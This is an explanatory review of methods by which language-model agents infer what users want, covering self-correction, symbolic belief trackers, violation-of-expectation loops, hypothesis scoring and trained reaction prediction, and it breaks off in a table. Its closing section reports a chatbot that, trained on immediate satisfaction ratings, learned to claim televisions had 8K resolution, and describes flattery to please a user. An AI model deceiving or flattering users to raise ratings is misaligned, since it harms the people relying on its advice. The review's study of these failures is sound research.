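A model that is right half the time benefits from reviewing its answers if it fixes wrong ones at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, the first rate has to be more than nine times the second. A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones will revise both about equally often, and a review can easily do more harm than good. Liu and colleagues cite work in which small reasoning models, below about 7 to 9 billion parameters, could correct some of their errors on reflection but often introduced new ones.

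Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, often verify steps and backtrack without a separate review. Explicit review can help recent models too. Cao and colleagues tried Self-Refine, the method of criticism and revision that Oh used as a baseline, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.4% without outside feedback, so the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves is now wrong. But the model got 56.6% of the questions right in at least one attempt, which means that on about 4% of the questions it produced a right answer and still finished with a wrong one.

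Better reasoning has not reliably improved models' self-judgement. In the programming tests by Barkan and colleagues, reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues, limited to digit-manipulation tasks, in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

The successes also come mostly from problems that contain everything needed to find the mistake, like the arithmetic in Oh's test. A model won't discover the man's worry about his gas bill from "It's cold in here" alone, even if it reasons better.

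### Checks by separate programs

A designer can avoid relying on a model's self-judgement by having ordinary code do the check. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for stories with PDDL-MIND, a system they built to find out what theory-of-mind tests measure. The system is named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation for describing actions by their preconditions and effects.

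The researchers first wrote rules for seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. GPT-4o translates a story into a starting state and a list of these actions. The program checks each action's preconditions in order, for instance that a container is present before someone opens it. If the preconditions hold, the program applies the action's effects and records the new state, including who has seen or heard what; otherwise, it skips the action. GPT-4o then uses this record to answer the question.

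Without the verification step, the model gets the translated actions but no record of the states they produce. Accuracy on three tests was:

| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without verification | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| With verification | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The questions in MMToM-QA are about what people believe or are looking for as they move around a house. The 10.9-point gain on this benchmark combines the benefits of rejecting impossible actions and tracking the results of possible ones, and the experiment does not measure them separately.

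The program checks that the actions obey the rules but doesn't check that the translation matches the story. In one story, David opens several kitchen cabinets, but the model had labelled a cabinet as a place instead of a container. The program rejected opening it, so the model answered from a record in which he had seen no cabinets.

Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining failures and traced 13 to errors in the record and 27 to the model's reasoning from a correct record. In one of the 27, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The record correctly described what she did and saw, but the model wrongly concluded that she was looking for chips.

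*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) also uses a program to track what each character in a story has observed and believes. If Mary is out of the room when someone moves her ball, the program's record of where she believes it is doesn't change. The program then looks for the answer that fits this record, while a language model helps with the translation and audits the proof. Across five tests, GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% by itself and 95.6% with UserHarness.

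The rules scored 75.6% without a language model and 95.3% with Qwen3-32B. The researchers had refined the rules using the test questions, though not the answers, so the rules may work better on these tests than on new stories.

They also let models replace the program's answer whenever they judged its proof to be flawed. Accuracy fell with every model tested. The models rejected many correct proofs and caught few of the wrong ones. When a program is right 95% of the time, a reviewer breaks even only if it fixes wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, so even a fairly good reviewer could lower accuracy. But these models were also poor at telling good proofs from bad ones.

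Both programs work because a story provides a record of events and fixed rules determine what follows from them. If Mary didn't see the ball move and nobody told her, she still believes it is where she left it. The rules for inferring what someone wants are much looser. Someone who passes over the chips probably doesn't want them, but she may be saving them for later. Errors persist even in UserHarness on questions about social goals, such as whether a speaker means to help or hinder someone.

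A program connected to the man's heating could verify that the thermostat was at 17, that he had set it himself, and that 22 would use more gas. If he had set a spending limit, it could enforce that too. But no rule can determine from those facts whether he would rather be warm or save money tonight.

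## Testing hypotheses against what the user says next

The next message from the man in the cold room might settle what he wants, which no rule can do. Suppose the agent turns up his heating and predicts that he will thank it, but he types, "What's that going to cost me?" The agent now has to explain why its prediction was wrong, and the obvious explanation is that he is worried about the bill.

Psychologists call a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens a violation of expectation. Since the 1980s they have used these mismatches to learn what babies expect before they can talk, and some designers of language model agents have borrowed the idea.

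### Surprise in infants

*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to a 1985 study of 5.5-month-olds. Researchers showed the infants a screen swinging through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. They then placed a box in the screen's path. In one event the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the hidden box, and in the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen it many times. When the box stood outside the screen's path, they did not look longer at the full swing. The infants had apparently expected the hidden box to stop the screen.

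Later experiments tested what infants expect of people and other agents. In one, an agent repeatedly reached for the same one of two objects, and the researchers then swapped the objects' positions. Infants of 5 to 9 months looked longer if the agent now reached for the other object, apparently because they had credited it with a preference. They did not look longer if the second object had been absent or hidden from the agent during the earlier trials. Similarly, if a travel agent program offers a user only one hotel and she accepts it, the program should not record "likes modern hotels", because accepting the only option does not reveal a preference.

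At 7.5 months, infants look longer when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under its middle, which is possible but breaks a rule they have learned about how much support a box needs. Before about 11.5 months, they don't react when an object changes color out of sight, because they don't yet keep track of color. An agent can make both kinds of mistake. When something surprises it, it can tell that part of its picture is wrong but not which part. If its picture of the man leaves out money, a remark about money may not surprise it.

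Psychologists use violation of expectation mainly as a research method, but designers care more about a related finding, that surprise improves learning. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months. The infants learned more about objects that had just behaved impossibly than about those that had behaved normally, and explored them in ways that suited the kind of violation they had seen. *Violations of social expectations enhance infants' learning* reports a similar effect in infants aged 16 to 19 months. When a person's preference suddenly reversed, the infants learned more about the object involved and, "to some extent", about the person. Learning about the person is what matters for an agent meant to understand its user, but the evidence for it is weaker.

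Surprise alone may not produce the learning. Cao, Liu and Feigenson (2025), in *Goldilocks Pattern of Learning after Observing Unexpected Physical Events*, taught adults invented verbs for events that violated up to three physical rules. The adults learned best after two violations and worse after three. Their ratings of surprise rose with each violation, but the explanations they could offer rose and then fell, much as learning did. The differences in learning only just reached statistical significance, but they fit an earlier result. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, found that infants stopped exploring a surprising object once they had been given an explanation. If this is right, an agent needs a step that explains the mismatch as well as one that detects it.

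Paulus (2022) argues that the infant method relies on too many questionable assumptions and that psychologists should abandon it. The dispute is largely about whether a long look reveals an expectation. A language model can write down its expectation before the event, so designers who borrow the idea avoid that problem.

### A tutor that predicts its student's reply

Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023), in *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*, built such a loop into Bloom, a free AI tutor that ran on GPT-4. On each turn it works as follows:

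1. The model reasons about the student's state of mind, lists likely next messages, and lists further information that would improve the prediction.
2. The program uses that second list to search a store of facts about the student. The model then revises its prediction in the light of what the program finds.
3. When the student replies, the model compares the reply with the revised prediction and writes down how, if at all, the student violated its expectation.
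4. From this comparison, the tutor's last message, the prediction and the reply, the model derives one or more facts about the student. The program discards duplicates and stores the rest.

Suppose a tutoring model has explained photosynthesis at length and predicts a follow-up question about chlorophyll, but the student writes, "can you just quiz me". The model might store her preference for quizzes over long explanations, retrieve it the following week, and use it to predict her next reply more accurately.

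The stored facts make up a user model, and the student never has to answer questions about herself. But each fact is inferred from very little evidence. A student who loves long explanations might ask for a short one because she has a test in ten minutes. The loop checks new facts for redundancy, but Leer and colleagues describe no step for removing facts that turn out to be false.

A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. If the heating agent expects thanks and the man writes "OK, thanks" while annoyed, his reply doesn't violate the expectation and the agent learns nothing. MIDCA's gardening agent had the same weakness.

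### What the tutor experiment measured

To test the loop, Leer and colleagues ran two versions of Bloom with real users. One used the full loop, and the other predicted the next message from the current conversation alone. They kept conversations of at least three turns, 59 with the full loop and 55 without it. GPT-4 then rated how accurate each prediction had been:

| Rating | With the full loop | Without it |
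|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 35 (10.6%) | 96 (15.1%) |
| Somewhat accurate | 78 (23.7%) | 77 (12.1%) |
| Neutral | 17 (5.2%) | 22 (3.5%) |
| Poor | 90 (27.4%) | 170 (26.7%) |
| Wrong | 109 (33.1%) | 272 (42.7%) |

They dropped the neutral ratings and counted the top two ratings as good and the bottom two as bad. With the full loop, 113 of 312 predictions (36%) were good, compared with 173 of 615 (28%) without it. A chi-square test gave 5.97, which means a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time if the two versions were equally accurate.

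That figure assumes 927 independent ratings, but the ratings came from only 114 conversations. Ratings from the same conversation tend to resemble each other because some students are easier to predict than others, such as one who answers everything with "ok". If conversations within each version were equally long, a correlation of only about 0.09 between ratings from the same conversation would make the result no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The real correlation could easily be higher.

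The whole gain also came from "somewhat accurate" predictions, whose share nearly doubled. The share of very accurate predictions fell by about a third, though that drop could be chance. The stored facts could have produced this pattern by helping the model avoid bad guesses, but they could equally have produced it by making its predictions vaguer. A vague prediction such as "She will ask a question or say that she is confused" is somewhat accurate for many students.

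GPT-4 graded its own predictions, so its grades may have favored the more elaborate ones from the revision step. Leer and colleagues call this assessment "naive" and recommend human labels. The version without the loop had no revision step, so some of the gain might come from revising the prediction rather than from the facts. A fairer control would have included a revision step too, perhaps using facts about a different student.

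The loop also slows responses, because it needs several extra calls to the model on each turn. Conversations with the loop supplied an average of 5.6 rated messages, compared with 11.6 without it, and Leer and colleagues think the slower responses probably contributed to the difference. The experiment may therefore compare the early messages of patient students with a mixture of early and late messages from everyone, and students may be easier to predict early on.

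Even a flawless version of this experiment would have measured only how well the tutor predicted students' replies. Nobody tested whether students learned more with the loop or liked it better. Better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better help, because the tutor influences what the student says next. For example, a tutor that asks only yes-or-no questions will predict the answers very well. The experiment shows that the loop can run in a live product, and it gives some reason to think that facts drawn from past surprises reduce future ones, but it provides little evidence about whether students got closer to what they wanted.

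### Scoring hypotheses by the reply they predict

UKA, the system in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, keeps up to three hypotheses about what the user needs. After the user replies, it computes how probable the reply is under each hypothesis, without first writing a prediction.

To do this, the program instructs the assistant's own model to act as a user with a particular need, $u_i$. It shows the model the conversation, including the real reply, and reads off the probability of each successive token. Nothing new is generated. If the reply has $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the score of the hypothesis is the average log-probability

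$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(x_k \mid \text{conversation so far},\, u_i),$$

and the program turns the scores into a belief, a set of probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Suppose the hypothesis that the man wants to save money scores −2.0 on his latest reply, and the hypothesis that he wants more heat scores −2.5. UKA then treats the first as $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable as the second, which gives a probability of about 0.62 to saving money and 0.38 to heat.

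A full Bayesian update would add the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. For a reply of 20 tokens, the totals are −40 and −50. With equal priors, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one, so saving money gets a probability of 99.995%, whereas averaging favours it only slightly.

The milder result has some merit. A language model's token probabilities depend on many things besides the user's need, such as punctuation and phrasing. If one hypothesis makes the model's predictions slightly chattier, small differences on each token soon add up to an overwhelming one, which averaging prevents.

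Averaging over tokens also gives a polite reply less weight. Suppose 15 of the man's 20 tokens are thanks, which are equally probable under both hypotheses and so give no evidence for either. The other 5 are a question about what this will cost, and each favors the money hypothesis by 2. The average difference is then $5 \times 2/20 = 0.5$, and UKA arrives at 0.62. Without the thanks, the average difference would have been 2 and the probability 0.88.

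UKA's formula also has no term for what the agent believed before the latest reply. If the agent gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and the man then writes "ok", which is equally probable under both, a Bayesian update would leave those probabilities unchanged, but UKA resets both to 0.50. The earlier conversation is still in the prompt, but it only helps the model predict his words. Older evidence mainly affects later beliefs by determining which hypotheses remain on the list, since UKA drops the ones that score worst.

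### Replacing weak hypotheses

An incomplete list of hypotheses was a serious problem for AutoToM, which could assign complete confidence to the best hypothesis in a bad set. UKA partly addresses this by having the model write a new hypothesis if there are fewer than three, or if belief remains spread too evenly across them. It also treats the list as incomplete if a new hypothesis fits the user's reply better than all the existing ones. If the list gets too long, UKA drops the least probable hypothesis.

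UKA prompts the model to refine its description of the user based on the user's latest dialogue, then scores the new description by how well it predicts that same dialogue. A new hypothesis such as "he is impatient and wants figures" may therefore beat an older and better one merely because the model wrote it after seeing the user's last message. UKA could avoid this by scoring a new hypothesis only on later messages.

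The system's hypotheses last an average of only 1.89 turns, in conversations of up to ten. This could mean that UKA learns fast, but it could also happen if each new message brought in a description tailored to it. The probabilities UKA assigns to its three hypotheses are also close to even. In a test with the Seed-1.6-36B model, the highest exceeded the lowest by an average of only 0.083, which is about the gap if the three probabilities were 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29.

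Scoring every word also favors descriptions of how the man talks over descriptions of what he wants. A description such as "gives short, grumpy answers" makes nearly all his words more predictable, while a description of what he wants affects only a few of them. But the agent has to decide what to do about the thermostat, and a description of his style is less useful for that.

### Choosing a reply that separates the hypotheses

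What the man says next depends partly on what the agent says to him. If it replies "That sounds miserable", he will probably agree, whether he wants heat or savings. Offering to turn the heating up to 22 is a better test, because he will accept if he wants heat and object if he is watching his bill.

UKA estimates this before it replies. It drafts four candidate replies, and for each one it has the model play the user under each of the three hypotheses, three times over. That makes 36 simulated reactions per turn. An embedding model converts the reactions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If $e_i$ is the average for hypothesis $i$, $\mu$ is the average over all hypotheses and $M$ is the number of hypotheses, the candidate's score is

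$$S_u = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(e_i,\mu).$$

The score is 0 if the user would react the same way under every hypothesis. It is about 0.29 for two hypotheses whose reactions are entirely unrelated, so that their embeddings are at right angles. The formula gives every hypothesis equal weight, so a reply can score well for distinguishing two hypotheses that the agent already considers unlikely.

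Each candidate gets a second score, $S_k$, for how closely it resembles the advice in UKA's memory. The program builds this memory from practice conversations with simulated users. After each reply, the model judges whether the user's mood improved or worsened and writes a lesson about what to do in such a situation. One lesson is to answer an irritated user briefly and avoid repeated questions. These lessons are about people in general, unlike Bloom's facts, which are about one student.

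During practice, UKA picks the candidate with the highest $S_u - S_k$, which favors replies that reveal something new and that its memory does not yet cover. In use, it picks the candidate with the highest $S_k + S_u$, which favors familiar advice that is also revealing. Reserving the riskier strategy for simulated users seems right, since the most revealing reply may well anger some people.

### How well UKA works

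The main ablation used Sentient Eval, a test in Chinese in which DeepSeek-V3 plays users with hidden goals. A user's mood starts at 40 out of 100, and the same model moves it by up to 10 points after each reply. The score is the average final mood over 80 conversations. With Qwen3-235B as the assistant, the results were:

| Version | Final mood |
|---|---|
| Full UKA | 82.9 |
| Simulated reactions replaced by the probability of the reply itself | 82.5 |
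| Without user hypotheses and uncertainty | 79.2 |
| One reply per turn, with no choice among candidates | 78.1 |
| Random lessons from memory | 76.3 |
| Without stored lessons | 70.5 |
| Plain prompt to act as a therapist | 63.4 |

Removing everything that concerns the particular user lowers the score by 3.7 points, and removing the stored lessons lowers it by 12.4. Most of UKA's gain over a plain prompt therefore seems to come from general advice about comforting people, though hypotheses about the particular user add a little.

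The 36 simulated reactions add even less. One version ranks candidates by the probability the model assigns to its own reply, a measure unrelated to telling hypotheses apart, and scores within 0.4 points of the full system. Cutting the list to a single hypothesis makes $S_u$ zero for every candidate and gives a score of 80.9. With 80 conversations, differences of this size could be noise.

The effect of removing user modelling varies by type of user, which the averages don't show. Without it, the score falls from 69.4 to 61.7 with negative users, who reject help and criticise the replies, but rises from 88.4 to 92.8 with avoidant users, who keep their feelings to themselves. A plausible explanation is that people who push back provide plenty of evidence about what they want, while a reply like "it's fine" is consistent with almost every hypothesis. However, each group is only a fraction of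 the 80 conversations, so these differences may be due to chance.

Annotators also tested UKA's beliefs more directly. They saw a simulated user's true settings, which the assistant never sees, and picked which of two descriptions inferred by the assistant matched them better. Their choice agreed with UKA's preferred description between 65.3% and 85.7% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. This is one of the few experiments in the field that compare an inferred intent with the intent behind the conversation. The top figure is good, but the lowest is much less impressive, especially with only 40 dialogues per model. Because the annotators had to choose the better of two descriptions, the one they chose could still be wrong.

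A belief whose probabilities must add up to one is poorly suited to users who want two things. When the researchers gave each simulated user a second need, UKA's three hypotheses became more varied and their probabilities even closer to equal, which is reasonable. But the final score fell from 0.698 to 0.653, probably because one reply often cannot serve two conflicting needs.

For the human preference test, three annotators read 40 pairs of dialogues for each of four combinations of test and model, without knowing which system had produced which. The figures are how often they preferred UKA:

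| Test and model | Over a plain prompt | Over PRINCIPLES |
|---|---|---|
| ESConv, Seed-36B | 80% | 58% |
| ESConv, Qwen3-235B | 75% | 48% |
| Sentient Eval, Seed-36B | 45% | 58% |
| Sentient Eval, Qwen3-235B | 58% | 65% |
| Average | 65% | 57% |

PRINCIPLES also stores lessons from practice conversations but tracks no hypotheses about the user, so the second column is a better test of whether the hypotheses are useful. An average of 57% over 160 pairs could plausibly be due to chance.

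In the combination with the 45% result, the model that played the users and judged their moods gave UKA a final mood score of 73.0, against 59.2 for the plain prompt, but the people who read the conversations slightly preferred the plain prompt. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 4.6 Opus as the simulated user, UKA's lead over the plain prompt with the same assistant shrank from 13.8 points to 5.7.

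Some of UKA's success may therefore depend on the kind of simulated user it interacted with. This is a particular concern because UKA scores hypotheses by the probability of the user's words. Its simulated users are language models, which tend to write sentences that other language models rate as probable, whereas real people make typos, change the subject and get interrupted.

### Predicting an opponent in a game

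Games remove most of these difficulties. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that writes hypotheses about other players' strategies and keeps the ones that predict their moves. In one game, two players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, then duel. The opponent might always play rock, or play whatever beats the agent's last move.

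Before a duel, a language model predicts the opponent's choice separately under each of the best hypotheses so far, up to five of them. Afterwards the program compares the predictions with what the opponent played. A correct prediction earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, and each hypothesis has a value $V$ that moves part of the way towards the latest reward:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V).$$

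The agent scores its hypotheses with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised to describe how animals learn from prediction errors. Once a hypothesis reaches a score of 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it. Until then, it uses the newest hypothesis.

If a hypothesis starts at zero and keeps predicting correctly, its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so it passes the 0.7 threshold on the fourth duel. One wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23, and it needs three more correct ones to pass again. Even a hypothesis with a value of 1 would drop to 0.4 after one mistake. The rule is strict, but it lets the agent notice quickly when an opponent changes strategy.

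This agent keeps a record of how a hypothesis did in earlier rounds, which UKA does not. Its hypotheses gain value only from predictions made in advance, unlike UKA's new hypotheses.

In the duelling game, the agent had the highest average reward against all nine kinds of opponent. It earned 50.5 against an opponent that always plays rock, while the best rival method earned 17.9. Its lead was negligible against the opponent that counters the last move (23.2 to 21.1). Rewards stayed around zero or below while the agent gathered information, then rose sharply around when a hypothesis passed the threshold. Cross and colleagues also tried versions that generate hypotheses without testing them. GPT-4 sometimes worked out the right strategy by reasoning alone, but not consistently, and testing improved the results.

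A correct hypothesis does not guarantee good play. Cross and colleagues report that their agent often identified its partners' strategies in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma too, but OPRE, a method that learns by trial and error over a huge number of games, had the highest average score in eight of the ten scenarios. Their agent scored lower partly because it walked across the map for resources that had been available nearby. Some fixed strategies also do well in that game without identifying the partner.

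Even in a game this simple, the agent cannot tell two hypotheses apart while they make the same predictions. If it keeps playing scissors, an opponent that always plays rock and one that counters the last move will both play rock every time, so both hypotheses would reach the threshold together. The agent can find out which is right only by playing something else and watching the opponent's next move. The heating agent has the same problem when the man says "OK, thanks", and UKA tries to solve it by searching for revealing replies.

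Cross and colleagues suggest tutoring and chatbots as future uses, but hypotheses would be harder to test there. A student can type anything, whereas a duel has only three possible outcomes, which the program can check exactly. A game also has many duels, while Bloom's conversations with the full loop averaged fewer than six rated messages. A hypothesis has to be right about 85% of the time to keep an average value of 0.7 under the rule above, but only 36% of Bloom's predictions were good, even with GPT-4 as the judge.

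A designer could make the predictions coarser, for instance by predicting only whether the user will accept, object or change the subject. Coarser predictions would be easier to get right and to check, but more hypotheses would lead to the same prediction. For example, the man would object to the heating whether he was worried about his bill or liked sleeping in a cold room.

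## Predicting the user's reaction before replying

Agents that learn from violations of expectation have to wait for the man in the cold room to answer their offer before they find out that he objects to a higher heating bill. If an agent could predict the objection, it could address it in the draft. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this. Their system, CToM, writes a draft, predicts the user's response, and revises the draft if the predicted response sounds dissatisfied. UKA also simulates reactions in advance, but uses them to find replies that will reveal what the user needs.

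### One draft through the loop

On each turn the model writes a plan of two or three sentences and then chooses one of three actions. If it asks, the program sends its question to the user. If it commits, the program submits the last draft the user saw and ends the conversation. If it drafts, the program starts a loop that the user does not see.

Suppose the man says "It's cold in here" and the model chooses to draft. Its first draft offers to set the heating to 22 degrees. The program then opens a turn labelled as the user's, and the model writes the man's predicted reply, "What's that going to cost me?" The program classifies this reply using fixed word rules, which count question marks and phrases such as "wrong", "still" and "could you" as dissatisfaction. Because the reply contains a question mark, the program holds the draft back. The model writes another draft with the first one and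 the predicted complaint in its prompt, but no further instructions on how to use them. The new draft suggests drawing the curtains and closing off unused rooms, and mentions that more heating would raise his bill. The predicted reply is now "Good idea, thanks", so the program sends the draft. It allows at most three revisions and sends the last one whatever the predicted reply.

In an example from the paper, the model asks the user about the tone of an article and then drafts it. It predicts that the user will complain about a weak section on Ultron, so it rewrites the draft, and the user accepts the first version they see. A model without this loop shows the user three long drafts, and the user has to correct it twice.

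### Training on replies to drafts that nobody saw

The same model writes the drafts and the predictions, and two signals train it. The first is a prediction loss, which measures how improbable the user's reply was under the model, given the conversation and the drafts so far. CToM trains the model to reduce this loss, which is the negative of the average log-probability that UKA uses to score hypotheses without changing the model.

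The replies come from a simulated user with hidden information about the task. During the conversation, the simulated user answers only the draft it sees, so the program later presents each discarded draft to it and records its reply. If the simulated man's hidden information includes his gas bill, his reply to the first draft might be "No, leave it, I can't afford that." A model that gave each token of this reply a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 per token. If training raises the probability to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.2.

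The second signal is reinforcement learning. The program runs each task four times and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the runs that scored above the group's average. The score for a run is

$$R = T - 0.01\,C,$$

where $T$ is task success from 0 to 1 and $C$ is the user's effort, also from 0 to 1. Half of $C$ depends on the number of user turns, 40% on how much text the assistant shows the user, and 10% on how much the user writes. Hidden drafts cost nothing.

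Although effort has a weight of only 0.01, it counts a great deal when the runs in a group are equally successful, because the method divides each run's difference from the average score by the spread of scores in its group. If four runs all solve a maths problem, with efforts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their scores differ by at most 0.002, but after the division the easiest run gets a push of +1.22 and the most laborious one gets −1.22. Effort hardly counts when runs differ in success. In a group with three successes and one failure, each success gets only about +0.5.

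Zeng and colleagues also cap the prediction loss so that its influence on the model is never more than half that of the reinforcement learning. Without the cap, the model might learn to predict complaints well but do the task worse.

### What the prediction adds

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and Qwen3-32B simulated the user. The maths scores are the percentage of competition problems solved, and the coding scores are the percentage of tests passed. The writing scores measure how much of a hidden reference article's word sequence the submitted document reproduces, on a scale of 0 to 100.

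| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| CToM without the prediction loss | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| CToM without either | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 |

CToM beats ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.5 points in maths, which is more than twice the standard error of the difference, and by 2.1 points in coding, which is well within the error. Both comparisons are also confounded, because the ordinary version used a plainer prompt with no planning or hidden revision, and on coding and writing it submitted its first program or document and stopped.

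The versions without the prediction loss make a better comparison because they keep the loop and the prompt. Adding the loss raised the score by 1.8 points in maths, 4.1 in coding and about 1 in writing, though none of these gains is clearly larger than chance. Without the effort penalty, adding the loss raised all three scores by larger amounts. Six gains out of six would happen one time in 64 if each were a coin toss, so the loss probably helps. But Zeng and colleagues trained each version only once, and a second run of the same version could easily differ by a point or two.

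Training with the loss made the model better at predicting its simulated user. Word overlap between predicted and actual replies, again out of 100, was 19.7 in maths, 43.8 in coding and 35.8 in writing, compared with 14.0, 12.8 and 15.8 without the loss. A judge model that compared meaning instead of wording also preferred the trained predictions. On coding problems where the first program failed at least one test, CToM's score eventually recovered to 46.2, compared with 40.5 without the loss.

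With the reward held fixed, the prediction loss cut the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, but barely changed it in maths. These reductions are relative to another version of CToM. In writing, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 17.9 with no user replies after the opening request, while CToM scored 19.1 with an average of 3.9 replies. Some users would reasonably prefer a slightly worse document that required no further replies.

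After training, CToM rarely asked questions except in writing, where they made up 33% of its actions, compared with 3% in coding and none in maths. To test whether it had stopped trying them, Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying its actions. The share of questions rose to 22% in maths, 21% in coding and 46% in writing, and the scores fell by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points respectively. Only the fall in maths is clearly more than noise, and a maths problem is fully stated, so there is little to ask. The bonus also rewards variety rather than useful questions, so the result is weak evidence on whether well-chosen questions help.

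### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had earlier used simulated users to decide which replies to reward. During training, a program continues the conversation from a candidate reply with a simulated user, usually for two more turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. Each score adds up task success, a penalty for length, and a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

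In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply provides code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. The other candidate asks which settings the user wants. A judge that looks only at the two replies rates the code higher because it seems more complete. Both replies score zero on task success, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question leads to correct code two turns later, so it earns a much higher reward.

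CollabLLM runs its simulation only during training. In use, it writes one reply and sends it, while CToM may write four drafts and four predictions. Both systems' rewards cover the whole conversation, so CToM's distinctive addition is that the model states the reaction it expects and revises its draft in response. Zeng and colleagues used two of CollabLLM's datasets but did not run CollabLLM, and the two systems use different base models, so nobody knows which approach works better.

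Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version solved 16.5% of maths problems, up from 12.5%, and 13% of the programs it wrote worked, up from 11%. Its score for interactivity in writing rose much more, from 62 to 92, but the training reward had included a rating of nearly the same thing.

The strongest evidence for CollabLLM comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with an assistant, without knowing which one they had. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated the document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. CollabLLM users also finished about 10% faster. These ratings came from the people whose intent the assistant had to infer. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while some CollabLLM users had to repeat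 information they had already given.

### Information that only the user has

When CToM is in use, the model checks its own draft by predicting what the user will say, using the same conversation it used to write the draft. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if the model lacks something only the user knows, revising based on a guess makes it overconfident, and it should ask the user instead.

The training does add knowledge about users in general. The simulated user's replies draw on hidden notes, so over hundreds of tasks the model can learn which omissions people tend to complain about. If most simulated users who mention the cold are worried about money, the model will learn to predict that worry. This would help the retired man, but it would also lead the model to suggest curtains and closed doors to a woman with the flu who would gladly pay to be warm.

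Zeng and colleagues tested no human users and describe such tests as the most important next step. Real replies may be harder to predict, and they are also harder to interpret. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with language models while privately noting why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. These thoughts were difficult for frontier models to infer from the conversation. One person preparing for a conference abroad thought the model's packing checklist was generic, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Giving a model the private notes improved its predictions of what users did next by a relative 41.7%, so the conversation leaves out a lot of what drives their behaviour.

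The same data suggests a problem with CToM's word rules. In ordinary conversations, 57% of user messages extended or built on the previous task, and only 2.9% asked for another attempt at it. A pleased user might well write "Great, could you add a map?" CToM's rules list both "could you" and "add" as signs of dissatisfaction, so an accurate prediction of this message would send a good draft back for revision. The rules came from the replies of simulated users, who were told to accept a draft if it was correct and otherwise say what was wrong with it.

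A model can also learn the quirks of its simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent whose training reward stayed high while its real competence fell, because it had adapted to a simulated user that varied too little. More varied replies prevented this. A later section discusses whether simulated users are good stand-ins for people.

Real conversations could supply some of the training instead. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used 14,000 logged user conversations. They showed a model the user's next message, measured how this changed the probability of each token in the earlier answer, and trained the model towards the changed probabilities. If someone asks for "YES or NO" and later complains that the answer rambled, the extra words become less likely. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following instructions rose from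 83.9% to 85.0%, with small gains on the other tests. CToM could use such logs for drafts that users saw, but no log contains a reply to a discarded draft, so that half of its method seems to need a simulated user.

### Learning to please

A draft can fail CToM's check because something is wrong with it or because the user will not like hearing it. Suppose a novelist asks whether her manuscript is ready to send to agents, and the model drafts an honest reply that the middle third drags. It accurately predicts her response, "Really? Everyone else loved it." The program counts the question mark as dissatisfaction and has the model write another draft. The easiest way to get a happier prediction is to praise the book, but that would serve her predicted mood instead of her goal of finding out whether the book is ready.

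In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise simulated shoppers, rewarding it for the satisfaction ratings they gave immediately after deciding what to buy. As training went on, the ratings rose, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

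They then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the shopper's requirement, before asking for the rating. In a study with 200 people, the two training methods gave these results:

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
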